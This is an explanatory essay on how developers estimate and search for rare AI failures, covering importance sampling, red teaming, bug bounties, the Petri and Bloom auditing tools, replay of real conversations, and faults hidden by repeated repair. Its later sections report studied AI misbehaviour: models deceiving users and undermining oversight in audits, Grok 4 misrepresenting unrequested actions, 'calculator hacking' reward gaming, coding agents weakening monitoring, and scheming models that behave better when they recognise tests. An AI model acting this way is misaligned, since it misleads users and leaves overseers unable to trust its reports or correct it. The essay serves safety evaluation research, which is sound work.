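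Angell and colleagues applied this to whole answers. They made the modified model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the original's internal activity, which weakened its tendency to refuse. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer attempts. They then used extreme value theory, as Jones and colleagues had, to forecast the average and worst harm on queries outside the test. They found that innocent rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so results from one wording don't reliably predict what users will encounter.

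Importance sampling fails if the modified model misbehaves in a different way from the original. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* gives the example of a modified model that learns to say "numbskull" when the original is more likely to say "buffoon". The estimate then covers the wrong insult and comes out far too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. An estimate can therefore be wrong even when the samples contain many failures. A developer can reduce the problem by drawing some of the samples from the original model.

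Long answers also cause difficulty. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction for every word, the weight of a 10,000-word answer differs from 1 by a factor of about 10^43, and a few extreme weights can determine the whole estimate. Angell and colleagues limit this by having the modified model write only the opening and the original write the rest. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end badly.

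### Estimating a failure without finding it

All these techniques work by producing examples of the failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that this may be impossible for the most dangerous failures, because there are too many possible inputs to search. The center wants methods that estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one.

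Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with importance sampling. They used tiny language models with one, two or four layers, and asked how often a random input would make a model choose a particular token. The models always chose the most likely token, so only the inputs were random. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight types, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. They tested the methods on tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would probably not produce even one example of a given token.

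The two importance sampling methods changed the inputs but not the model. One sampled individual tokens more often if they pushed the model towards the target. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it could find tokens that had this effect only in combination.

For the alternative, activation extrapolation, Wu and Hilton recorded the model's internal activity just before it chose a token. They split each record into two parts, combined every first part with every second part, and counted how many combinations would lead to the target token. This turns *n* real records into *n*² artificial ones, so a few tens of thousands become billions. The count is accurate only if the two parts vary independently. A cruder version measured how far the target token usually was from being chosen and fitted a bell curve to that distance.

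The two importance sampling methods did best. The token-by-token method was better on the smallest models and the random walk was better on larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The method that recombined records came next, and the bell curve barely improved on giving the same guess for every token.

Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth pursuing, and they illustrate why with a hash function, a program that turns any text into a scrambled string. Finding a text that produces a chosen string is infeasible, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero. But the strings are about equally likely, so it is easy to calculate the chance that a random text produces the chosen one. A model that behaves well until it sees some unusual sign that it is in real use could pose the same problem. A developer might never guess the sign, but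 could perhaps estimate from the model's internal activity how often the model would do something catastrophic.

That is still an aspiration. Wu and Hilton's inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, which are unlike real requests. A single forbidden token is also easy to filter out, whereas the behaviour people fear involves long answers or plans of many steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often produces no examples of the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero, while treating uncorrelated parts of the internal activity as independent tends to overestimate it.

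That paper instead approaches the rare event through a series of easier steps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to models whose internals the researchers can't see. Suppose one prompt in ten gets an unusually long answer, and one in ten of those gets a much longer one. After five such steps, the researchers would be studying something that happens once in 100,000 prompts, without having to find anything rarer than one in ten at any step. They tested ten open models, along with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. But the failures they studied were excessively long or repetitive answers, whose severity a program can easily measure. They also warn that, because their prompts were artificial, the results are useful for comparing models but not for predicting failure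 rates in actual use.

### Real conversations and longer tasks

Forecasting how a model will behave after release requires test queries like those the public sends. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers replayed conversations from an existing ChatGPT model, with users' identifying details removed, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and later compared the counts with what happened after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all.

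When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Its forecasts of rates were generally within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward used in training. The true rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, 21 times the predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live product, such as tools that behaved differently, and think engineers could fix many of these differences. Many rates hardly changed from the previous model, so assuming no change was about as accurate overall as the replay, which was most useful for the rates that did change.

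Replaying conversations makes a test more realistic but no better at finding very rare failures, since it still counts failures directly. A developer could, in principle, combine realistic queries with a forecast of the extremes by measuring elicitation probabilities on replayed conversations and extrapolating from them.

Testing would take much longer for agents that work for hours. Estimating elicitation probabilities for 1,000 hour-long tasks, with 1,000 attempts at each, would take a million hours of work and still miss most failures rarer than one in 1,000. The agent's surroundings also have to respond realistically each time, which Williams and colleagues found difficult when tools depended on the state of outside systems.

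Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied Jones and colleagues' forecasting method to an agent that takes many steps. They believe this is the method's first use outside language models. The agent moves around a small grid towards a goal while avoiding traps. Instead of the elicitation probability, they measured how far the agent falls short of the best possible result on each layout. The method carries over to such an agent, but they could calculate this shortfall exactly in a small, fully known world, which nobody can do for an agent working on a company's computers.

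### Where the forecasts fail

The grid experiment also shows how a forecast can miss a separate kind of failure. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. A sample of 96 layouts usually contained none of these dangerous layouts, while a deployment of 1,920 had about three. The line through the sample's worst scores therefore described only ordinary layouts, and its forecasts were much too low. The same thing can happen with a chatbot if some dangerous type of query is too rare to appear in the sample but common enough to appear in use. If scores on ordinary queries carry no information about that type, a better way of drawing the line won't improve the forecast.

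Schwarzer and Niekum found signs of this outside artificial examples. They took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried. Jones and colleagues had mostly seen overestimates, but one model wrote all their queries about each substance from one set of instructions, so those queries were probably more alike than the public's would be.

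As a remedy, Schwarzer and Niekum trained models to fail more predictably. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst leaks much less likely. The training needed a safeguard to keep it from improving the forecast by making leaks more likely. Without it, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Developers who reward a model for being predictable should therefore also check that its behavior hasn't become worse.

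Even a change in usage that looks slight can ruin a forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of tasks can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ enormously in their worst cases. When they drew the sample only from the mildest attempts to get the password and the deployment from harsher ones, the forecast's squared error more than quadrupled. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so that the company can update the forecast as users' habits change and estimate how much longer it can safely keep the model running. This suits a staged release, but the company has to see the queries, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

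Attackers are harder to account for because they don't draw queries at random. In the worked example, the line predicts that the worst of a billion queries would succeed about 45% of the time. Ordinary users might take months to send a billion queries, but an attacker who learns from each attempt might find an equally effective one after a few thousand. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of exposure to attack. Jones and colleagues tested only adversaries who don't adapt.

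These forecasts also require somebody to define the failure in advance. When OpenAI's update to GPT-4o began flattering users, no test before release had measured sycophancy, so there would have been no scores to extrapolate. Replaying conversations is more useful here, because auditors can search the new model's replies for behaviour that nobody has listed. Williams and colleagues found that such an audit would have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release. For new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, however, the smallest rate they expected to detect was about 0.003%, or one reply in 33,000. In a product that gives a billion replies a day, an unlisted failure just below that rate could happen almost 30,000 times on the first day.

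## Searching for failures before users meet them

Developers who can't wait for a rare failure to turn up by chance can search for it. In adversarial search, people or programs choose inputs that seem likely to make a model fail, and use each result to choose the next input. Red teaming is the best-known form of adversarial search.

Because searchers choose hard cases, a failure they find gives the developer something to study but doesn't show how often users will meet it.

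The value of an empty search depends on the searcher. Suppose the search has a probability *s* of finding a certain failure if it exists. A search always comes back empty when there is nothing to find, and comes back empty with probability 1 − *s* when there is. An empty result therefore multiplies the odds that the failure exists by:

**1 − *s***

Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden fault. If a search would find such a fault 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 9%. If the search would find it only 13% of the time, the probability falls to about 47%. The 13% figure comes from *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, in which Anthropic's researchers built an AI agent to investigate other models. They gave it a model with a planted fault, which the agent identified 13% of the time under standard settings. Planting faults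 is the most direct way to measure how often a search finds them, although natural faults may be harder to find.

### What weaker versions reveal about stronger ones

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, looked for rare failures in two kinds of program trained by reinforcement learning. One drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body and failed if the body fell over. A fully trained version of the second program typically failed once in 110,000 attempts, so its own failures would have given a search method almost no examples to learn from.

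Earlier versions had failed much more often. During training, researchers at DeepMind recorded each starting position, which version was running and whether it failed. They trained a neural network on these records to predict how likely the program was to fail from any starting position. The search then drew many positions at random, ran the program only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the program failed.

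| Typical number of attempts to find one failure | Car | Human body |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Search guided by earlier versions | 5 | 33 |

In the typical case, the guided search needed 198 times fewer attempts than random testing to find a failure for the car, and 3,100 times fewer for the body. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the body fall once, more than the program needed for its whole training.

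Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting positions that had caused failures during training. For the human body, this usually found failures about ten times faster than random testing, but in one case it found none. It also found none for the car. A program can learn to handle the particular positions it failed on and still have the underlying weakness. Developers should therefore use a record of old failures both to check that they are gone and to work out what they have in common, so as to search for new ones.

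The guided search could also estimate failure rates, because the researchers knew how much it favoured risky positions and could correct for this with importance sampling weights. They needed 15,000 attempts to get within a factor of three of the body's true failure rate 95% of the time, compared with 510,000 for random testing. They then used the method to choose among 50 versions of the program saved during training. After 500,000 random attempts, 36 had never failed, so random testing could not distinguish between them. The guided search picked a version that was over three times as reliable as the one random testing would have chosen on average.

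A company that has built many versions has many failures to learn from, which is a good argument for iterative development. But using those failures to find new ones assumes that new versions fail in ways related to the old ones. That assumption was reasonable for a body that had slowly learned to stand, but it is less safe for a language model that gains new abilities. OpenAI's long-running model kept trying to get round restrictions where earlier models had usually stopped, so the earlier models' failures would have been a poor guide to how it would fail.

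### Training a filter against human attackers

A developer can also train a model on the failures a search finds, then search again. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research tested this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), using a task where failure was harmless but easy to recognise. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any sentence in which a character got hurt. The researchers treated each injury the classifier missed as if it were a catastrophe.

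The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier classified as safe. In the second, GPT-3 reworded those passages to produce thousands more. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers added the new examples to the training data.

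| Average time for a contractor to find a failure | Before the three rounds | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The repaired classifier was clearly harder to fool, and the passages that still fooled it tended to describe milder or less direct injuries. But 44 minutes of work would do little to stop a determined attacker. The researchers also found worse failures than their contractors had, partly because they searched differently, so the contractors' results alone would have made the classifier look safer than it was.

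On ordinary passages, the training made no measurable difference. Among 2,447 injurious passages from a random sample of about 100,000, the original and final classifiers each missed two. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the training could have halved the rate without a detectable change in this sample.

The classifier missed few cases mostly because Ziegler and colleagues set it to reject anything even slightly suspicious, which made it block about a quarter of harmless passages. This hardly affected the quality of the stories because the language model could always generate another sentence. A developer can't be so strict when few answers are acceptable, such as when a user needs one particular piece of medical advice.

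### An auditor, a target and a judge

Automated auditing gives most of the contractors' work to language models. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a free tool that tests one model, the target, by having another talk to it. An audit goes as follows:

1. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, called a seed instruction. One seed has a wealth manager ask the target for investment advice. Among the client files is a note that the firm will change the target tomorrow to favour risky investments.
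2. A second model, the auditor, turns the seed into a detailed scenario. It writes the target's standing instructions and invents tools for it, such as email or a file system.
3. The auditor plays the user and makes up the results whenever the target uses a tool. If an approach leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another.
4. A third model, the judge, picks out the important passages of the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, including deception of the user and attempts at self-preservation.
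5. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revises the seeds.

Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. In the audits, models lied to users, tried to undermine oversight and cooperated with harmful requests. Some models, acting as agents inside an imaginary company, also tried to report it to outsiders for wrongdoing even when the documents plainly described something harmless, such as pouring clean water into the sea. Few people would have thought to test for this failure. Anthropic suspects that the models were following a story pattern in which secrets are always sinister.

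Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seeds to 181. Two auditors ran each seed once, which gave 362 conversations per target, and three judges scored each conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results among the models of that time. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when the user asked. The new version also made scenarios more realistic, so that targets would be less likely to recognise them as tests. However, some targets overlooked an opportunity to misbehave once the auditor had buried it among ordinary material.

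In May 2026 Anthropic released a third version of Petri and gave the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Independence matters because the tool ranks Anthropic's models against those of its competitors. The most useful addition for testing agents is Dish, which runs the target model inside the software its users would have. Meridian Labs explains that the target then gets its real standing instructions and tool definitions, so the auditor has less to invent. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

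Automated audits save researchers a lot of time. Anthropic's staff spent more than an afternoon building a test of how much models depend on their written reasoning, and later rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. This makes it practical to test many more ideas, but people still have to supply them. According to Anthropic, current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch and much better at producing variations on one that a person has described. Petri may not find a sycophantic model if nobody writes a scenario about flattery.

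The models that run the audit also make mistakes. In the first version, Gemini 2.5 Pro forgot it was the auditor in about 10% of conversations and acted as though it were the target. When the same judge scored a transcript twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. GPT-5 scored OpenAI's models more favorably than other judges did. Researchers lose some time reading transcripts flagged by mistake, but they may never open one in which the judge missed a serious failure.

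Anthropic also warns that Petri's scores are rarely meaningful in absolute terms. They depend on how many seeds invite a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. The scores are more useful for comparing models given the same audit.

### From one example to a measurement

Once a search has found a failure, the developer needs to know whether it was a fluke. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion to Petri that helps check this. The researcher specifies one behaviour, and Bloom generates many situations in which it might appear. A model then acts out each situation with the target model, and a judge scores how strongly the behaviour was present. Bloom reports the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. Petri 3.0 can use Bloom directly, so a researcher can move from a surprising transcript to a larger test of the same behaviour.

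Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, including encouraging users' delusions and favouring their own work when judging it against alternatives. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. The project took a few days. By the rule of three, a model that never misbehaved in 300 conversations could still misbehave in 1% of similar ones, so Bloom measures fairly common behaviour in situations chosen to provoke it. It can't provide a failure rate for ordinary use.

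The researchers also checked whether Bloom could detect known faults. They gave ten models secret instructions to behave oddly and compared each with the same model without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two in nine cases. In the tenth, the instructions told the model to promote itself, but the unaltered model did this about as often, so Bloom's result was correct. This is encouraging evidence for *s* when a fault is common. However, a model instructed to behave oddly does so readily, so the test provides little evidence about faults that appear once in 10,000 conversations.

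Gupta and colleagues also found that the results of a search can depend heavily on which model does the searching. They gave several models the same scenarios to act out with the altered targets, one of which had instructions to become more and more peppy as a conversation went on. That target scored only about one point higher than the normal one when GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, but around six points higher with other models. A developer who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the target was normal.

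Bloom's best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, gave scores that had a correlation of 0.86 with the researchers' own on 40 transcripts they had scored by hand, and agreement was best at the two ends of the scale. That is good enough to sort transcripts, but 40 examples across 12 behaviours are too few to show how often the judge misses any particular behaviour.

### Training a model to find the right question

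Petri's auditor is an ordinary language model with instructions. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead train a model, the investigator, to find prompts that produce a chosen behaviour, such as a false statement. They start with a model that takes an answer and produces a prompt that might have led to it. They then use reinforcement learning to reward it for prompts that make the target model more likely to behave in the chosen way. They also try to keep the prompts varied, because the investigator could otherwise keep repeating one successful trick.

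Rare behaviours make this training difficult. Suppose a prompt produces the behaviour once in a million answers, and a small change to the prompt raises this to once in 10,000. The behaviour is now 100 times more likely, but 100 sample answers to each prompt would almost certainly contain no failures, so the investigator would learn nothing. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of the nonprofit research lab Transluce says the lab solves this by sampling from a separate "proposal" model, which gives a smoother reward.

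The reward is a lower limit on how likely the behaviour is, which Transluce calls the propensity bound. The idea is close to importance sampling. Suppose the proposal model shows the behaviour in every answer *x*, which it gives with probability *Q*(*x*), while the target would give the same answer with probability *P*(*x*). If *p* is the target's true probability of showing the behaviour in response to the prompt, then:

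**log *p* ≥ average of log(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))**

For example, suppose half of the proposal model's answers are 100 times less likely to come from the target than from the proposal, and the other half are 10,000 times less likely. The base-10 logarithms of these ratios are −2 and −4, which average −3, so the target shows the behaviour at least once in 1,000 answers. Importance sampling averages the ratios instead, which gives about one in 200. The bound is lower because the average of several numbers' logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the numbers' average.

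Unlike an importance sampling estimate, the bound remains true when the proposal model misses some kinds of failure. But a low bound isn't evidence of safety, because the proposal model may just have matched the target poorly. The bound also applies to only one prompt at a time and doesn't show how many users would send a similar one.

According to its description in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce has used the bound to train agents that write realistic prompts for open-weight models, including Llama 3.1, Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5. Realism matters because any user might send an ordinary-looking question, whereas nonsense strings that confuse a model would come mainly from attackers.

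### Tests built from real use

All of these searches begin with someone's idea of what might go wrong. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced production evaluations, which start instead from what users have already asked. The replay method of Williams and colleagues, described earlier as a way to forecast failure rates, develops the same approach.

OpenAI counts known kinds of misbehaviour in the new model's replies, and can also have an automated auditor search the replies for unfamiliar kinds. If the auditor finds one, OpenAI adds it to the list of behaviours to count and estimates its rate before releasing the model.

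Such an audit would have caught calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT across the releases they studied. They ran the audit after the fact and acknowledge that one relatively common behaviour is limited evidence of what the method can detect.

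They also compared the replay with an older kind of OpenAI test, which uses real prompts that had previously made models misbehave. Both tests covered 13 cases in which a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the older test got seven right, about as many as guessing would. Uesato and colleagues had a similar problem when they reran old failures. Prompts that made an earlier model fail are useful for checking repairs, but they give a distorted picture of how the next model will behave.

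Agents need a more elaborate replay because their tools can change the systems they act on, so a new coding model tested on live systems might do the damage that the test is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A model that had to pick the real session out of a pair chose the imitation 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still spot differences.

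Outsiders can do something similar with public data. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three GPT-5 models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. That is surprisingly accurate for conversations a few years old, but the accuracy may not hold for agents, which people rarely used at the time.

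The choice of users can matter even more than the age of the data. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports on sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. In one collection, SWE-chat, a judge found that agents had seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions. It found no such cases in 3,671 sessions from Transluce. By the rule of three, the true rate in the Transluce sessions is probably below 0.1%, so the difference is far too large to be chance. A company that tested its agent only on sessions like these might think the problem was very rare.

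Replay also uses only past conversations, so it can't test uses that a new ability will make possible. It usually misses very rare failures too. To find these, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, which would combine replay with the kind of search Uesato and colleagues used.

### What people and bounties add

Human red teamers are slow, but they can recognise failures that nobody has listed and change their approach when they notice something odd. Experts can also judge whether a dangerous answer would work, which an automated judge may get wrong. The developer pays for their time whether or not they find anything, and each failure costs more to find as the model improves. With the tool that Ziegler and colleagues built, finding 1,000 failures would have taken about 220 hours of work before the three rounds of training and about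 430 hours afterwards.

In a bug bounty, a company offers a reward to any outsider who reports a valid failure. Software companies have long used bounties to find security holes. A bounty can attract far more people than a company could hire, with more varied skills, and the company pays only for results and for the staff who check the reports.

If a company pays a fixed reward for each failure found, people have less reason to search as failures become harder to find. Suppose a failure takes 15 hours to find on average and the reward is $2,000, so a searcher earns about $133 an hour. If repairs to the model double the time to 30 hours, the searcher earns about $67 an hour, and skilled people may stop looking. The company will then receive fewer reports even if serious failures remain. It should raise the reward as the model improves and record how many people took part and for how long.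 Otherwise, it won't be able to tell whether reports fell because the model became safer or because people searched less.

Bounties also favour failures that are easy to prove. Someone who gets a model to answer a forbidden question can submit the conversation. Someone who suspects that a model gives a subtly misleading answer once in 10,000 times would have to do an expensive study first, and the bounty's rules might not cover the problem. Most outsiders can't use a model that a company keeps internal, so a bounty wouldn't have found the faults that OpenAI's employees encountered in its long-running model.

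| Method | Finds most easily | Main cost | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red team | New kinds of failure and those that need an expert to recognise | Hours worked, with or without a result | Anything outside a small group's experience |
| Bug bounty | Failures that outsiders can reach and prove | Rewards and staff to check reports | Failures that the rules exclude or that take too long to find |
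| Automated audit | Variations on situations that a person has described | Computing and time to read transcripts | Situations nobody thought of and failures the judge overlooks |
| Replay of real use | Failures in ordinary conversations | Computing and access to users' records | Very rare failures and new kinds of use |

These methods miss different failures, so a developer gains more from combining them than from doubling the effort on one. A red teamer who finds strange behavior can turn it into a seed for Petri, use Bloom to see how readily the model repeats it, and look for it in replayed conversations to estimate how often users will encounter it. Independent teams would also help, but only to the extent that they miss different failures.

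## When repeated repair hides a fault

When a search finds a failure, the developer usually trains the model until the failure stops appearing in tests. The developer can't tell from the results whether the training removed the fault or taught the model to fail only in situations the tests don't cover.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth considers this one of the most likely ways for AI development to go wrong. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he accepts that trying a design, seeing what breaks and trying again works well in most fields. He thinks humanity probably survives if it also works for AI, so he concludes that anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should study the cases where it doesn't. His readers already knew of two such cases, a sudden jump in capability and a model that behaves well in order to deceive its developers, but most of the essay is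 about more ordinary ones.

### Rewards for looking good

Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers soon write software that fails without producing a message. Customers have as many problems as before, and eventually they have more, because the company no longer sees what it needs to fix.

He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score comes from people's ratings, has the same effect. People regularly overlook certain kinds of mistake, so training favours those mistakes over the ones they notice.

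Suppose raters give 5 points to a model that admits it doesn't know something. They give 8 to a convincing wrong answer if they miss the error and 1 if they notice it. If they notice half the errors, a wrong answer averages 4.5 points, so the model scores higher by admitting ignorance. If they notice only a quarter, a wrong answer averages 6.25, so training rewards bluffing. The model will therefore learn to be honest about subjects the raters know well and to bluff about the others. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive and isn't very capable.

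Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it was the only alignment method he knew of that makes problems harder to see. That seems too strong, since training on any imperfect judge's scores can hide problems, whether the judge is a person or a program. He does extend the argument to companies that notice a problem and train away its signs without fixing the cause.

One objection is that organisations routinely reward people for hiding problems, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth agrees that such rewards are common, and says the public often learns of the hidden problems only after a disaster. He thinks humanity has survived because it was hard to kill everyone with twentieth-century technology.

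### Questions nobody thought to ask

A developer can also miss a problem that isn't hidden. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The design works, and the owner publishes the plans without thinking to ask whether the generator would be easy to turn into a bomb. If asked, the model would have correctly answered that it would.

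More testing of the generator would not have helped, because it worked as advertised. The automated auditors described earlier can search a model's replies for bad behaviour that nobody has listed, but in this case nothing was wrong with the reply, and the danger was in what other people could do with it.

Wentworth doubts that an AI could tell people what to ask. He imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. To the lord this looks like witchcraft. One AI adviser warns him that the powder will explode, while another says that the ritual lets the enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to judge between them, even if they debate in front of him. He could try the recipe himself, but then he would be following instructions he doesn't understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust. Choosing a human expert is similarly hard, because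 people who know little about a subject are bad at telling good experts from poor ones.

Some harms also take too long to appear for testing to catch them. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, whose effects on people's minds would not have shown up in a laboratory. A sufficient test would have had to expose a large population for decades, as general use of the petrol did. If an AI product did similar damage over 20 years, a company that released a new version every six months would have released 40 more before the first clear evidence appeared. It could then repair the latest version, but the earlier ones would already have done their harm.

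### Goals that nobody can measure

Trial and error also requires a way to tell success from failure. Wentworth quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, on the difference between persuading Bob to vote for Alice and helping Bob work out whether he should. Someone who wants to persuade Bob can try several approaches and see which works, but there is no comparable test of whether Bob has reached the right decision by his own standards. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and to raise people's reported satisfaction than to improve their lives.

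Christiano expects people to manage for a while by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. As the systems become more complicated, this work will depend on trial and error, and therefore on measures that can mislead. He thinks there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

This objection matters more for some uses than others. A company knows that it doesn't want a coding agent to delete a customer's files, and it can count how often that happens. Good advice about a marriage is much harder to define, and users' approval is a poor measure of it, as OpenAI found when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users.

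Readers of Wentworth's essay objected that he treats the loop as either working or failing. One commenter argued that feedback comes in degrees, since it varies in speed and accuracy, and some fields allow more trials than others. People can also restate a difficult problem to make it easier to test. For example, researchers who wanted models to report what they really know found a version of the problem in which they could propose simple solutions and look for counterexamples. The commenter added that concentrating on the cases where iteration fails makes sense only if people can make progress on them, and that most technical progress comes from iteration. The reply was that making hidden problems visible enough to work on is one of the main approaches, and the chief reason to study what happens inside models.

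The commenter's view is more useful to a developer than the all-or-nothing version because it leads them to ask how many faults each round of repair really removes.

### One hundred faults

Suppose a model has 100 faults and the developer's tests can detect 80 of them. In each round, the developer works on 20 of the faults the tests still detect. Half of these are fixed, and the other half remain but stop showing in the tests.

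| After round | Faults the tests show | Faults the tests don't show | Real faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| 4 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

After four rounds the tests show no faults, but 60 remain. Forty of them were once visible. If the model starts with *N* faults, the tests can see a share *v* of them, and a share *h* of repairs only hide the fault, the number left at the end is:

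***N* × (1 − *v* × (1 − *h*))**

In this example, halving the share of repairs that only hide a fault removes more faults than making the tests perfect. If the tests detected all 100 faults but half of the repairs still only hid them, 50 faults would remain. If the tests stayed as they were and only a quarter of the repairs hid the fault, 40 would remain.

The model is still better than it was, with 60 faults instead of 100, but a clean result can lead the developer to release it more widely. If every fault causes the same amount of harm per use and the developer triples the number of users, total harm rises by 80%. The developer would also have no warning, since none of the remaining faults are visible.

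Real faults differ in severity, and a repair may hide one fault and weaken another. Nobody knows what *h* is for today's methods. Developers could estimate it by planting faults in a model, training against their visible signs, and then looking for the faults with a test not used in the training.

### Training a model not to act covertly

*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an experiment that comes close to this, run by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. OpenAI compares a scheming model to a stock trader who breaks the law and hides it so well that he looks as honest as his colleagues and better at the job.

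The researchers built test situations and counted covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They found problematic behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They then trained versions of the two OpenAI models to read and reason about written principles against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

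OpenAI cautioned that covert actions are only a stand-in for scheming and that a few serious failures remained. It also said that the results depended on being able to read and trust the models' written reasoning, and that the models may have behaved better partly because they had become better at recognising tests. OpenAI added that it had no evidence that the models in public use could suddenly begin to scheme in seriously harmful ways.

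Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers can estimate it by counting how often a model mentions in its reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that some of the alignment training had at least doubled it. He also compared an early and a late version of a model from a larger reinforcement learning run, in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. That run was separate from the training against covert actions, so the increase can't explain the thirtyfold fall, but it suggests that ordinary training can also make models more aware of tests.

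How much of the fall could evaluation awareness explain? Suppose that o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and that its behaviour is otherwise unchanged. If it recognises tests at random, then:

**measured rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)**

If the model recognised tests at random, it would have to recognise about 97% of them to bring a real misbehaviour rate of 13% down to a measured 0.4%. That is far more than anyone reported, which would suggest that most of the improvement was real. But recognition may not be random, because a situation that strongly tempts a model to cheat may also look especially artificial. If the model recognised exactly the tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, it would need to recognise only about 13% of all tests. Researchers therefore need to know which tests models recognise as well as how many, and models may recognise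 some without mentioning it.

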